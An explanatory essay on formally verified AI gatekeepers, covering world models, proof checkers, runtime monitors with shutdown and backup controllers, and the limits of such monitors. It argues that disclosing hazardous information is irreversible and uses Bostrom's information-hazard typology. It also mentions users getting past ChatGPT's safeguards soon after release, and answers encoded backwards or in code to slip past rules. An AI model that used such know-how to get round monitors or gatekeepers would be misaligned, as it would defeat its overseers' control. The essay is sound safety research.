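# Disclosure of hazardous information as an irreversible action for formally verified AI systems

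## What a verified AI system guarantees, and what an information hazard is

A formally verified AI system is one whose outputs take effect only after a separate program has checked a mathematical proof that they are safe. Here, "safe" means only that an output stays within a written standard of acceptable effects, so long as the world behaves as a written model describes. Engineers already rely on proofs of this kind for aircraft controllers and small pieces of critical software. Disclosure is the release of an output to any person or system outside the verified system's control. Disclosing dangerous knowledge is a harder case because disclosure is instant and irreversible, while any misuse may come months later and depends on what other people choose to do.

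Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) introduced the name "guaranteed safe AI" in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* for a family of designs in which an AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee relative to an explicit model of the world. They were reacting to the usual way of checking AI models, in which developers try many inputs and ask skilled people to attack the model (red-teaming). Such testing can find faults, but it can't establish what the model would do with an input nobody tried. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They want AI to become safer in the way bridges did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a deeper theory to work from.

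### How an output gets released

Suppose a pharmaceutical company uses an AI assistant for drug research. The assistant reads the literature, runs simulations and proposes compounds. It has just drafted a recommendation to make and test a molecule. In a guaranteed safe design, the draft stays inside the system for now.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. For a proposed drug, it would relate the molecule's structure to its effects in the body, and so predict what happens if the company follows the recommendation. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. For automated medical research, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a specification that bounds the "pathological potency" of the molecules the system identifies, which limits how much damage any of them could do. The verifier proves or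 bounds how far the output meets the specification under the world model. A safeguard called the gatekeeper passes the draft to the company's chemists only if the verifier accepts it.

The proof can come from the same kind of AI model that the gatekeeper is meant to contain. In *Safeguarded AI*, the founding plan of a British research programme, Dalrymple (2024) proposed that a frontier model search for the proof and output it as a certificate, which a small program then checks line by line. Nobody has to trust the model, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A proof checker can be as short as a few hundred lines of human-written code.

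The definition can also be stated in symbols. S is the set of possible states of the world, A is the set of actions the system can take, and O is the set of observations it can make. A world model is a function m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)), where Δ stands for probability distributions and P for sets. For each state and action, m returns a set of probability distributions over the system's next observation and the resulting state of the world. A policy π is the system's rule for choosing actions. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model, and the verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m). The system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the result lies in some permitted set. The limits of that set depend on how much risk a society will accept, and Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave that decision to collective deliberation.

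A verifier can give a quantitative guarantee instead of a plain yes. The same paper ranks verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10 and calls only guarantees from the top three levels "strong". At level 8, the verifier runs for a finite time and reports how much of the space of possibilities it has not examined. At level 9, it gives a guaranteed upper limit on the probability of failure. A full proof is the special case where that limit is zero. Level 10 adds the requirement that a human can read and check the argument.

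### What the guarantee is relative to

All of these guarantees are relative to the world model. If the model leaves out some effect of the drug, even a flawless proof may not protect against it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* quantifies this risk. Suppose the proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The proof then supports a belief that the system will meet its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps and about 37% over 1,000.

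"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" replies to critics on this point that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that stating them in a world model at least lets outsiders challenge them. That seems right, and it is a reason to prefer explicit models to implicit ones, but an explicit model can still be inaccurate. Dalrymple therefore wanted teams of humans to audit the models, since the rest of the system's certification depends on them.

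Nobody can write a complete model of a patient, let alone a company, so the method depends on models whose omissions are harmless. Three terms describe what makes an omission harmless.

*Soundness* means that whatever the model or the verifier establishes, however vague, is true of the real thing. A sign that rates a bridge as safe up to ten tonnes is sound even if the bridge would carry fifteen.

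*Overapproximation* means that the model includes every behaviour that can occur, along with some that cannot. For example, a model in which a delivery van may travel at any speed up to 300 km/h covers every journey the van will ever make.

*Nondeterminism* means modelling unknown behaviour as a set of possibilities, without assigning them probabilities. A proof must cover every possibility. For example, a proof that a lift is safe must hold whichever button a passenger presses next.

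This caution makes the verifier reject some outputs that would have been harmless. The more outcomes the model allows for each output, the more outputs the verifier rejects. If the model allowed any outcome to follow any output, the verifier could not approve any of them.

Nondeterminism matters most when a system's environment includes people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and open to inspection, since such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They propose instead to give each person in the model a set of possible behaviours and require the specification to hold for every one. This works well for lift passengers, because the designer can make the lift safe whichever buttons they press. Under their definition of a guaranteed safe system, the world model should also cover all potential future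 effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overapproximate them. This bears directly on disclosure, because when the output is a document, those effects include whatever its readers go on to do.

### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He catalogued the ways knowledge can do harm but did not argue for secrecy in general, and he set aside how common or serious each hazard is and how it compares with the benefits of knowledge. He also noted that people often leave one another ignorant for uncontroversial reasons, for instance to keep a jury impartial or to run a drug trial with a placebo. Whether information is a hazard also depends on the person, since information that lets the police find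 a criminal is a risk to the criminal but good from most other points of view.

Information hazards differ from errors because they involve only true information. Bostrom's example of harm from a falsehood is that people may come to believe that a drug which causes cancer is safe, or that a safe drug causes cancer. If the research assistant made such a mistake, better science would correct it, but better science can't remove an information hazard, because the information is already correct. Truthfulness is among the properties that guaranteed safe AI researchers would like to specify. A verifier that enforced it perfectly would stop the false report about the drug but pass a true report that helps a poisoner, even though greater accuracy, if anything, makes that report more dangerous.

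Persuasive text does harm by changing what readers want or are willing to do, whereas the information hazards at issue here increase what readers are able to do without changing their aims. Giving a method to a poisoner who has already decided to kill and lacks only the means is clearly an information hazard. Bostrom did not count a dictator's order to invade, because the order causes harm as an act of command. The border is not sharp, though, since his categories include a hazard that comes from the manner of presentation, as when a vivid description provokes a reaction that dry prose would not.

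### The state of the work in 2026

The largest test of these ideas so far is probably Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In its first form, in 2024, it had one strand to build modelling languages and proof checkers, another to train AI systems to use them, and a third to try out the results in areas such as electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials. Dalrymple, then its director, also hoped that rival developers of advanced AI might agree to use their most powerful systems only behind such safeguards. They might find this rational if the programme could show that gatekeepers would be ready within about fifteen years and would provide more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime.

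In late 2025 the agency cancelled the plan's machine-learning strand. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities he had meant to pay for now seemed likely to arrive without his help. So the cancellation is not evidence that verification had failed. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moved the £18 million set aside for machine learning into tools. The political part of the plan also changed, because Ammann judged timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before and turned to making society more resilient instead.

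Applications now begin with cybersecurity. In early December 2026, according to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA was taking proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A separate team would then attack the software. Cybersecurity suits this approach because the outcome to rule out is a state of a computer, and the threat model lists what an attacker can do to it. Ammann notes that in an earlier American defence programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attack on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Meanwhile, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*, its theory teams are still working on the harder mathematical problem of how to overapproximate a wide range of other domains soundly.

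Even advocates of guaranteed safe AI doubt that it suits open-ended chatbots, because conversation can be about anything. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful may depend on many facts about the world, so the specification would need an extremely detailed world model. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm, and a measurable proxy for it tends to stop matching actual harm once a capable system optimises against it.

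That leaves narrower systems whose outputs people still read: research assistants, design tools and decision support. Ammann envisages several of these for later, including certified decision support, research and development planning, and clinical trial design. For complex scientific models, she expects that verification may have to shift from correctness to consistency, which would be a much weaker basis for a claim about harm. The original criteria for choosing applications give another reason for caution. Dalrymple looked for areas that scientists already understand well in principle, and where small differences in starting conditions do not lead to very different outcomes. What one unknown reader does with a report months later meets neither criterion very well. Perhaps tellingly, Dalrymple proposed that a diverse board, rather than a proof, decide whether to publish the machine-learning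 strand's algorithms, models and code, by weighing the benefits to humanity against the risks.

### The drug-research report

Suppose the assistant has now written a full report recommending a compound that passes the bound on potency by a wide margin. The report also includes a finding about what causes a dangerous side effect, so that the chemists can avoid it. The finding is true and may well save patients, but it would also help someone who wanted to poison people. Such information is called dual-use, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful purposes.

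A specification about molecules does not prevent this harm. The verifier can prove that the recommended molecule is harmless, and the gatekeeper then releases the report with the finding in it. ARIA's designers and their colleagues have considered a broader safeguard, a screening system that would reject any genetic sequence someone could use to make a pathogen or a toxin. But the world model in that example relates molecular structure to disease and does not include readers, through whom the finding causes harm.

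The model therefore has to include readers, and the obvious way to represent them is with nondeterminism. The company's chemists may file the report, forward it, publish it or lose it. Unlike the lift passengers, who could only press buttons the designer had installed, whoever ends up with the report may do anything within their power. If the modelled possibilities include a poisoner, the proof fails, as it would for nearly any report that contains useful pharmacology. If the modellers leave the poisoner out, the proof succeeds only because they have excluded the case that made the report a concern. Assigning probabilities to readers' actions would avoid both results, but would require evidence about how common poisoners are and how much a finding like this one would help them. The modellers would also have to decide what period the proof covers and what to compare the release with, since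 a determined poisoner might have found the same information in a library.

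## Why a disclosure cannot be undone and a short-horizon proof can miss it

The horizon of a proof is the length of time over which its guarantee holds. A short horizon is good engineering for most machines, because the proof is easier to find and an operator can renew it before it runs out. This approach is harder to apply to the drug-research report. The assistant's part ends when the chemists receive the report, but a poisoner who obtains the finding may not use it for months, so a proof about the next month can be correct and still miss the harm.

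### No action removes knowledge

Suppose the chemists receive the report, including the finding about the side effect. Reports are easy to copy, so within a day there may be copies in several mailboxes, in the company's backups and on somebody's laptop, and the assistant cannot count them. Even if the company tracked down every copy, the chemists would remember what they had read. Jefferson made both points in a letter of 1813, *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Isaac McPherson*, while discussing whether ideas can be property. He wrote that someone who receives an idea cannot get rid of it, and that the giver has no less of it, just as one candle can light another without growing dimmer.

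The assistant can send more messages, delete its own files or shut down, but none of these actions erases the disclosed information from a reader's memory or from a computer that somebody else controls.

A simple model captures this. Let K_t be the set of pairs (p, x) such that p, a person or system outside the assistant's control, has learned fact x from the assistant by time t, either directly or through other people. At each step,

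K_{t+1} = K_t ∪ D_t ∪ E_t

where D_t holds the pairs that the assistant adds by releasing an output, and E_t holds the pairs that outsiders add by passing on what they already have. The assistant chooses D_t and has no control over E_t. Since nothing in the formula subtracts, K_t is always contained in K_{t+1}, and a pair that enters the set never leaves.

People forget information and lose the laptops that store it. The formula leaves this out, so it overstates what outsiders know. That error is on the cautious side for a rule meant to keep outsiders ignorant, and it makes the model an overapproximation in the sense already described. A safety plan that relied on forgetting would depend on luck, because the assistant cannot cause it.

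### Contracts and stale secrets

A confidentiality agreement can discourage further disclosure, but it cannot undo a disclosure already made. If only one chemist reads the report and she has signed such an agreement, she has a reason to keep quiet. This makes new pairs in E_t less likely, but the pair (chemist, finding) stays in K. If she breaks the agreement, a court may award the company damages, but whoever she told will still know the finding. In a nondeterministic model, the agreement makes no difference unless the modellers assume that she will honour it, in which case the guarantee depends on that assumption.

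Governments sometimes try to take information back. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) allowed a US agency to reclassify information it had properly released to the public only under several conditions, including that it could reasonably recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. That might be possible for an archive folder that hardly anyone has opened, but not for a finding that a few hundred people have read. A visible attempt to recover the finding would also show everyone else what was worth looking for.

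The same order provided that a leak does not automatically declassify the leaked information. This corrects Jefferson's claim that an idea, once divulged, forces itself on everyone. A disclosure is irreversible for the people it has reached, but it does not reach everyone at once. After a leak to one person, K has gained one pair, and preventing the next thousand pairs is still valuable.

Other secrets can become useless as circumstances change. A stolen password no longer opens anything once the owner changes it, even though the thief still knows it. In the model, K stays the same while the rest of the world changes. Obama's order relied on this by requiring officials to set a declassification date according to how long the information would stay sensitive, with ten years as the default and 25 as the usual maximum. It exempted key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction from that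 maximum, presumably because they stay dangerous for much longer. The finding about the side effect is more like a design concept than a password, since human physiology will be much the same in 25 years. An antidote could make it less dangerous, but other people would have to develop one, and the assistant could not count on that when it released the report.

### The case for short horizons

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a finite period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless the verifier has approved it again. The verifier then has to reason only about what the system does in that period, which is a more tractable problem. They would also have a monitor check for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and disable the AI system if any appear. Switching off the controller of a moving car is dangerous, so they add a trusted backup that can bring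 the car to a safe state.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, worked out a backup of this kind in detail. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, such as computer-controlled cars and aircraft.) Their design has an unverified advanced controller that pursues the mission, an unverified baseline controller that proposes ways to reach safety, and a decision module, which is the only component that has to be correct.

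At each step the advanced controller proposes one command. The baseline controller extends it into a sequence that starts with that command and ends somewhere safe, for example with the car parked at the roadside. The decision module checks the whole sequence against a model of the vehicle. If the sequence passes, the module stores it as the new backup plan and carries out the first command. If the sequence fails, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the plan it already stored. Checking only the next state would not be enough, because a fast car one metre from a wall has not crashed but can no longer stop in time.

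A sequence of commands is *permanently safe* if, whatever disturbances occur, the vehicle stays in acceptable states while it carries out the sequence and then repeats the last command forever. A command is *recoverable* if, whatever disturbances occur, it leads to a state from which a permanently safe sequence exists. Similarly, a state is recoverable if a trusted backup can still keep the system safe from there. Mehmood and colleagues proved by induction that if the system starts with a permanently safe plan and the decision module is correct, the system stays safe regardless of what the two controllers output, because the module only ever replaces one permanently safe plan with another. In their simulations of F-16 aircraft, neural networks flying unsupervised caused a collision. With the decision module in place, 15 aircraft crossed a circle while staying 1,500 feet apart.

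The design therefore still accounts for the distant future. It can check the complicated controller only one command ahead because the backup plan covers all the time after that. A good backup plan is simple, such as parking a car and leaving it parked.

### No backup controller can restore secrecy

The same definitions apply to the drug-research assistant once its state includes K. A state is acceptable if no outsider has learned the finding, x, from the assistant. Before the release, "release nothing more and shut down" is a permanently safe sequence of commands. The release adds (chemist, x) to K, and no later command can remove it. Every later state is therefore unacceptable, so no permanently safe sequence exists and the release was not a recoverable command.

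This argument does not depend on how capable the backup is. Shutting down leaves K unchanged. A retraction goes to the same readers and points them to the passage that matters. The assistant could publish many false versions to confuse people who come looking later, but the chemist would still have the true one, and a drug company would now be circulating falsehoods about drug safety. Warning hospitals might well save lives by making an attack less damaging, but the attacker would know as much as before.

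Stopping is a good fallback for a car because the danger comes from the car's motion. But once the report is out, the danger remains even if the assistant is stopped.

### Two specifications for the same release

Consider how a verifier would treat the report under two different safety specifications.

A safety specification might require only "no harm within the horizon". If the horizon is one month, and nobody in the world model can misuse a hazardous finding that quickly, a report disclosing the finding meets the specification.

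The report fails the other specification, "end in a recoverable state". The verifier needs to check only one step ahead to detect this, because the release itself takes the system out of the recoverable states. A short horizon therefore becomes a mistake when the specification counts only harm and the harm occurs after the horizon.

The recoverability specification works only if the model's state includes who knows what. Suppose the modellers described only the compound, the patients, the laboratory's stock and whether the assistant is switched on. The world would then have the same description after a harmless report as after a hazardous one, and no specification written in those terms could distinguish the two. The verifier would correctly prove that a switched-off assistant is in a recoverable state. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a world model must describe the world in enough detail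 to express the specification and must cover all relevant future effects. A model that omits readers' knowledge arguably fails both requirements, but the verifier would still complete the proof, and a human auditor would have to notice the gap.

Every informative report, including the recommendation that the chemists asked for, permanently adds to K. If "recoverable" meant that K must not grow at all, the gatekeeper would never release anything. Mehmood and colleagues face the same difficulty. A decision module that rejects every new plan is correct by their definition, so they proved a second theorem about when the advanced controller keeps control. For the assistant, somebody has to decide which facts count as x.

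Defining acceptable states by harm would not avoid that work. If a state were acceptable only when nobody had been poisoned, even a silent assistant would have no permanently safe plan, because a poisoner might succeed without its help. The safety theorem requires such a plan at the start, so it would not apply.

### What a delay does to the numbers

The following illustrative figures show the effect of a delay. They are not based on evidence about how soon people misuse disclosed information.

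Suppose nobody misuses the finding in the first six months after its release, and each later month carries a 0.5% chance of a first misuse. A verifier that checks only the first month correctly computes a risk of zero. Over five years, 54 of the 60 months carry some risk, so the chance of misuse is 1 − 0.995^54, or about 24%.

Renewing the check every month does not solve the problem. At the first five renewals, the verifier finds no risk. From the sixth renewal on, it computes a risk of 0.5% for the coming month. That risk is the same whether the company renews the assistant or switches it off, because only the decision to release the report could have changed it.

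A five-year proof would include the 24%, but a world model is more likely to fail at some point over a long period than over a short one. If the chance of a model failure is at most 1% each month, the (1 − ε)^n rule of Dalrymple and colleagues gives a five-year proof a minimum confidence of 0.99^60, or about 55%. The other 45% is the maximum chance of a model failure during those five years, not the chance of misuse. After a model failure, the proof no longer supports any figure for misuse.

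The 55% figure assumes that the 1% limit applies in each month given no failure in earlier months. If failures in different months can be related in any way, the guaranteed minimum falls to 1 − 60 × 0.01, or 40%.

| Horizon | Chance of misuse by then | Minimum confidence that the model has held |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0% | 99% |
| 6 months | 0% | 94% |
| 1 year | 3% | 89% |
| 2 years | 9% | 79% |
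| 5 years | 24% | 55% |
| 10 years | 44% | 30% |

On these figures, no horizon is both long enough to include most of the harm and short enough to justify much confidence in the proof. The recoverability specification avoids this trade-off because the verifier can determine whether the finding is about to leave the system without predicting anything about the next five years. However, it does not estimate how likely the harm is, which a company would want to know before giving up a finding that could save patients.

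### Which rules a gatekeeper can enforce

Computer scientists have a precise account of rules that forbid something from ever happening. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A property P is a *safety property* if every run σ that violates it has done so irreparably after some finite number of steps:

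σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation β, σ_i β ∉ P

Here σ_i is the first i states of the run. Informally, a "bad thing" happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can make the run comply. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) showed how a simple machine can recognise many such properties by reading the states one at a time. The run violates the property when the machine has no permitted move for the next state.

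"Irreparably" here means that a violation stays in the history of the run, even though the world itself may recover. If a rule says that a cold store must never rise above 5°C, one warm minute breaks it permanently, even if the store cools down and nothing spoils. A disclosure is irreparable both in the run's history and in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" more loosely, for the most important requirements of any kind, so their specifications need not be safety properties in the strict sense, where every violation is irreparable.

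The rules "never release X" and "no misuse of X follows from a release" are both safety properties for the assistant, since a release and a poisoning are each identifiable events that nobody can undo. They differ in whether the gatekeeper can enforce them.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it just before it breaks a rule, and proves that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. One of its examples, close to the present case, is a rule that a program may send no messages once it has read a file. To enforce this rule, the monitor needs to remember only whether the program has read the file. A drug company could likewise forbid its assistant to release anything after opening certain toxicology records.

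Monitors cannot enforce every safety property, because a monitor must be able to stop a violation as well as detect it. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. Halting the program does not help, because the seconds keep passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) builds this limit into the theory by dividing actions into those a monitor can control and those it can only observe. A monitor cannot prevent a violation caused by an action it can only observe, so a rule is enforceable only if every violation comes about through a controllable action. A ban on logging in for three time units after a failure meets this condition, since the monitor can block the login. A requirement to deliver within three time units of a request does not, since the violation occurs when the clock ticks,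 which the monitor cannot control.

"Never release X" resembles the login rule because the violation is the release itself, which the gatekeeper controls. "No misuse follows" resembles the delivery deadline because the violation is another person's action. It is a worse case than the deadline, since a monitor can observe a clock but the assistant may never learn of a poisoning.

The gatekeeper can prevent misuse by blocking all releases of X, and Schneider's results support this, since a monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces any weaker rule that follows from it. But he adds that the stricter rule may forbid runs that would have done no harm. Basin and colleagues require an enforcement mechanism to stop every run that breaks the rule and not interfere with any run that keeps it. Blocking all releases of X meets only the first requirement. On the illustrative figures, 76% of these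 releases would have led to no misuse within five years, and the gatekeeper would have blocked them too.

A verifier does have an advantage over the monitors in these theorems. Schneider's monitors base their decisions only on what the program has done so far, and he explicitly excludes theorem provers, which can analyze what it might do next. In principle, then, a verifier could approve the releases that its world model predicts will be harmless and block the rest. But those predictions would be about individual readers, where the model is weakest, and if one were wrong, the gatekeeper would have nothing further to control. For a finding as dangerous as a poisoning method, the stricter rule seems better, at least until somebody has good enough evidence for the predictions.

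Even that rule is hard to write. Schneider warns that a ban on sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending one, including those deep in the system. The assistant's channels would include its log files and error messages as well as its reports. Defining X is harder still, because a report can reveal a finding without stating it. Whether one variable in a program reveals another depends partly on what the program would have output in other circumstances, so Schneider concludes that a ban on information flow is not a property of single runs, and therefore not a safety property. A monitor can only enforce some cruder rule that implies it, such as a ban on releasing any text that a checker recognises as containing X.

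## Kinds of hazardous information and what a checker could recognise

Before a gatekeeper can block every release of a given kind of hazardous information, someone has to define that kind in terms a program can check. Bostrom's catalogue of information hazards is an obvious starting point, since later guidance on dangerous research still uses its definition of the term. He sorted the hazards first by how the information reaches people and then by the harm it does.

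### Six modes of transfer

Bostrom distinguished six "modes" of information transfer. The third column below gives his examples, and the columns after it apply his modes to the drug-research report.

| Mode | Source of the risk | Example | Form in the drug report | What a checker must detect | Is the text enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific details | The blueprint of a thermonuclear bomb | Exact measurements of the side effect | A match with details that experts have listed | Nearly, for listed details |
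| Idea | A general idea, even without details | The idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission | One sentence on what causes the side effect | The idea in any wording, and what a reader could do with it | No, the reader's skill matters |
| Attention | Emphasis on something already known | Public debate about viral weapons, which suggests them to an enemy | A ranking of published compounds by danger | Whether the text points to an option that readers would have overlooked | No, readers' existing interests matter |
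| Template | A model that others can imitate | A firm's way of organising its work, which a rival copies | A log of how the assistant searched for toxic effects | Whether the same procedure would serve a harmful goal | Partly, since the procedure is visible but its other uses are not |
| Signalling | What a message reveals about its sender | Work on a topic that attracts cranks, which makes a scholar look like one | A warning attached to only one compound | What the assistant would have written in other circumstances | No |
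| Evocation | The manner of presentation | A vivid account of a fine wine, read by a recovering alcoholic | A graphic description of a poisoning | The effect of the style on a particular reader | No, the reader's state of mind matters |

Data hazards are the easiest kind for a checker to recognise. If experts have listed the dangerous blueprints or measurements, a program can search a report for them without knowing anything about the reader. But the search finds only what is on the list, and a research assistant is useful because it produces new findings.

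An idea hazard may contain no name or number that a checker could search for. Bostrom notes that a well-prepared developer may need only the general idea, and that just showing something is possible can make others more likely to succeed at it. A toxicologist might learn a great deal from a sentence about the side effect, even if it meant nothing to most people.

A checker cannot safely approve a text just because every fact in it is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, and an adversary has to search for a good one, so a text that narrows the search helps him. This is called an attention hazard. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical examples. The Geneva Protocol contained no method that a checker could have found, but when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in it, Japan took this as a sign that they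 thought the weapons useful, and developed its own. Al-Qaeda later began a biological programme in response to American concern about bioterrorism.

To detect a signalling hazard, a checker has to examine more than the report itself. Suppose the assistant adds a warning only to compounds that failed the company's confidential tests. A reader who knows this can tell that any compound with a warning failed, and also learns something when a warning is missing. Schneider found the same difficulty with bans on information flow.

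Some notation makes the role of the reader precise. Let h(y, r, w) be 1 if output y is hazardous when reader r receives it in world w, and 0 otherwise. The text alone settles the question for y if

h(y, r, w) = h(y, r′, w′) for all readers r, r′ and all worlds w, w′.

Strictly, even a data hazard fails this condition. Lewis and colleagues point out that only a large, state-like actor could build a nuclear weapon, even with perfect knowledge, so the blueprint is harmless in most hands. A cautious checker can ignore this and assume the worst reader and the worst world:

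H(y) = max over r, w of h(y, r, w)

Data hazards are easier to check than idea and attention hazards, mainly because a checker can treat every reader as dangerous without blocking much legitimate use. Hardly anyone has a legitimate use for a bomb blueprint, for example. The same rule would block much more legitimate use of idea and attention hazards, because some reader somewhere could misuse much of what a drug company needs to know.

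### Harms that involve a malicious or careless person

Bostrom's second classification, by effect, has more than two dozen categories. Many cover harms unrelated to malicious use, such as spoiled film endings, embarrassment, and insurance markets that fail because customers know too much about their own risks. Three categories concern information that enables someone else to do harm.

An *enemy hazard* arises when an enemy or potential enemy becomes stronger by obtaining information. A poisoner who reads the finding is a simple case. Bostrom's examples are mostly military, such as a country that develops a weapon and later faces it in battle because a rival's spies obtained the plans.

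A *development hazard* arises when progress in a field gives people new capabilities that cause accidents or that many different people can abuse, so it does not require a particular enemy. This category includes careless actors, such as a laboratory that repeats the assistant's experiments without proper precautions. Bostrom calls the distinction between this category and the adversarial ones "somewhat vague". A gatekeeper that examines one output at a time is poorly suited to development hazards, because a field can become dangerous through hundreds of reports that each add very little.

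The category that best fits a verified AI system is *information infrastructure misuse hazard*, the risk that an information system works exactly as specified and thereby serves a harmful purpose. Bostrom gives the example of a government database that a worse government later inherits. A research assistant that passes every check and helps a poisoner would be another. He also describes an email program that makes it too easy to reply to everyone in an address book, and leaves open whether this counts as misuse or as a malfunction. The same question would arise if a chemist forwarded a hazardous report to the wrong mailing list.

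### What makes a disclosure serious

Two disclosures in the same category can make very different amounts of harm possible. Lewis and colleagues deny that "bright lines" separate biological information that is only good for harm from information that anyone may safely publish. Their example is American policy on dual-use research, which applied to work that both fell under one of seven types of experiment and used an organism on a restricted list. A program could apply a rule like that, but they say it is easy to imagine hazardous work that the rule would miss. They suggest features for people to weigh instead, and four considerations matter most for the drug report.

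The first is specificity, meaning how fully the text spells out what to do. More people can use a recipe than a principle, because few can work out the recipe from the principle.

Novelty matters too. Lewis and colleagues would reserve high concern for information that adds significantly to the capacity for harm beyond what is already widely available. How much it adds depends on who the adversaries are. Publishing an easy finding does little to help a few sophisticated adversaries, who probably know it already or will soon rediscover it, but it may remove an obstacle that most members of a large, unskilled group would never have overcome.

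The danger also depends on how much skill a reader still needs to use the information. Many harmful projects require several pieces of knowledge. Lewis and colleagues argue that disclosing one piece is less hazardous the more of the others remain unknown, and that the hardest piece is the most hazardous. That piece may be practical know-how, which scientists seldom write down. Information can also substitute for other resources, so it is especially valuable to someone short of money or equipment.

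A simple model shows how these claims fit together. Suppose a poisoning requires n pieces of knowledge, and the poisoner would obtain piece i without help with probability p_i, independently of the others. The chance of obtaining them all is the product p_1 p_2 … p_n. If the report supplies piece j, the chance rises by

(1 − p_j) × (the product of all the other p_i).

If a poisoner needs three pieces of information and has illustrative probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.02 of obtaining each, the chance of obtaining all three is 0.9%. A report that supplies the easiest piece raises that chance to 1%, while one that supplies the hardest raises it to 45%. A checker might rate the two reports as equally technical.

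In the model, a piece's contribution can also grow after its release. At first, supplying the middle piece adds only 0.9 percentage points. If another laboratory later publishes the hardest piece, the middle piece accounts for 45 points, and the gatekeeper cannot take it back. Lewis and colleagues therefore recommend judging a hazard by present conditions and likely future trends, such as a technique becoming much cheaper.

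Finally, a finding is less dangerous if doctors have an antidote. This is a reason to keep it secret until an antidote exists, but secrecy can also delay the antidote. Lewis and colleagues describe researchers who withheld the genetic sequence of a newly reported toxin because no antitoxin was available. Withholding the sequence severely restricted the number of groups that could work on an antitoxin.

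A checker can assess only one of these four considerations, specificity, from the text alone. For the others, it would need a record of existing knowledge to assess novelty, a model of likely misusers to assess which skills they lack, and current medical information to assess countermeasures.

### The typology as a specification

If the company nevertheless adopted the rule "release no information hazard" and used Bostrom's categories as the definition, the verifier would soon have to check sentences that belong to several categories at once. An example is "Of the forty compounds we tested, only number 17 caused the side effect, at the dose given in the appendix." The dose is a data hazard. The sentence also shows that the effect is possible, draws attention to one compound out of forty, and reveals what the company has been testing.

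Overlap between modes matters if the company wants the gatekeeper to save the useful parts of the report rather than block all of it, because the remedies conflict. Deleting the dose removes the data hazard, but the report still directs the reader to compound 17. A visible gap may even make matters worse. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. The typology has no rule for choosing between these outcomes.

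Bostrom also deliberately left any measure of severity out of his definition of an information hazard. The definition covers both a film's ending and a weapon's blueprint, so a verifier that applied it literally would block both. Setting a threshold would require adding such a measure.

A further problem is the word "may" in the definition, since almost any discovery may help someone do harm. In a defence of the concept, the research group Convergence Analysis proposed keeping "information hazard" for cases with a specific reason to expect a risk, and using "potential information hazard" where there is only a general suspicion. All of biological research would then be at most a potential hazard. One reader, who had wondered whether the concept would become meaningless if it covered all basic research, welcomed the distinction and suggested measuring how far each potential hazard is from a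 concrete risk.

This helps people discussing a particular paper, since whoever calls it hazardous has to describe a path from the text to the harm, which others can examine. It helps a verifier much less, because failing to find a path does not prove that none exists. Lewis and colleagues hold that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it has worse consequences than overestimating it. A gatekeeper that followed this advice strictly would also block potential hazards, and therefore most research.

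Bostrom's simpler defence is that he never meant the label "information hazard" to settle what anyone should do. He wanted to supply a vocabulary and draw attention to overlooked risks, and he wrote that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is no response at all. That seems right. The typology was not built as a pass-or-fail test, but it works well as a set of prompts for a human reviewer, who might otherwise look for recipes and forget about signalling.

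### Rules for models and datasets

Several organisations have nevertheless turned categories like these into working rules by narrowing what has to be judged under each rule or by leaving the hardest judgements to people.

In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, which set out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) restricted hazardous information mostly by how specific it was. Under the heading "Don't provide information hazards", it told its models not to give detailed, actionable steps for activities that could harm people, whatever the context. A model could describe an illegal drug and its dangers in general terms but could not give quantities, temperatures or durations for making it. Writing the answer backwards or in code did not make it acceptable. Such a rule is aimed at data hazards and still allows models to share most ideas.

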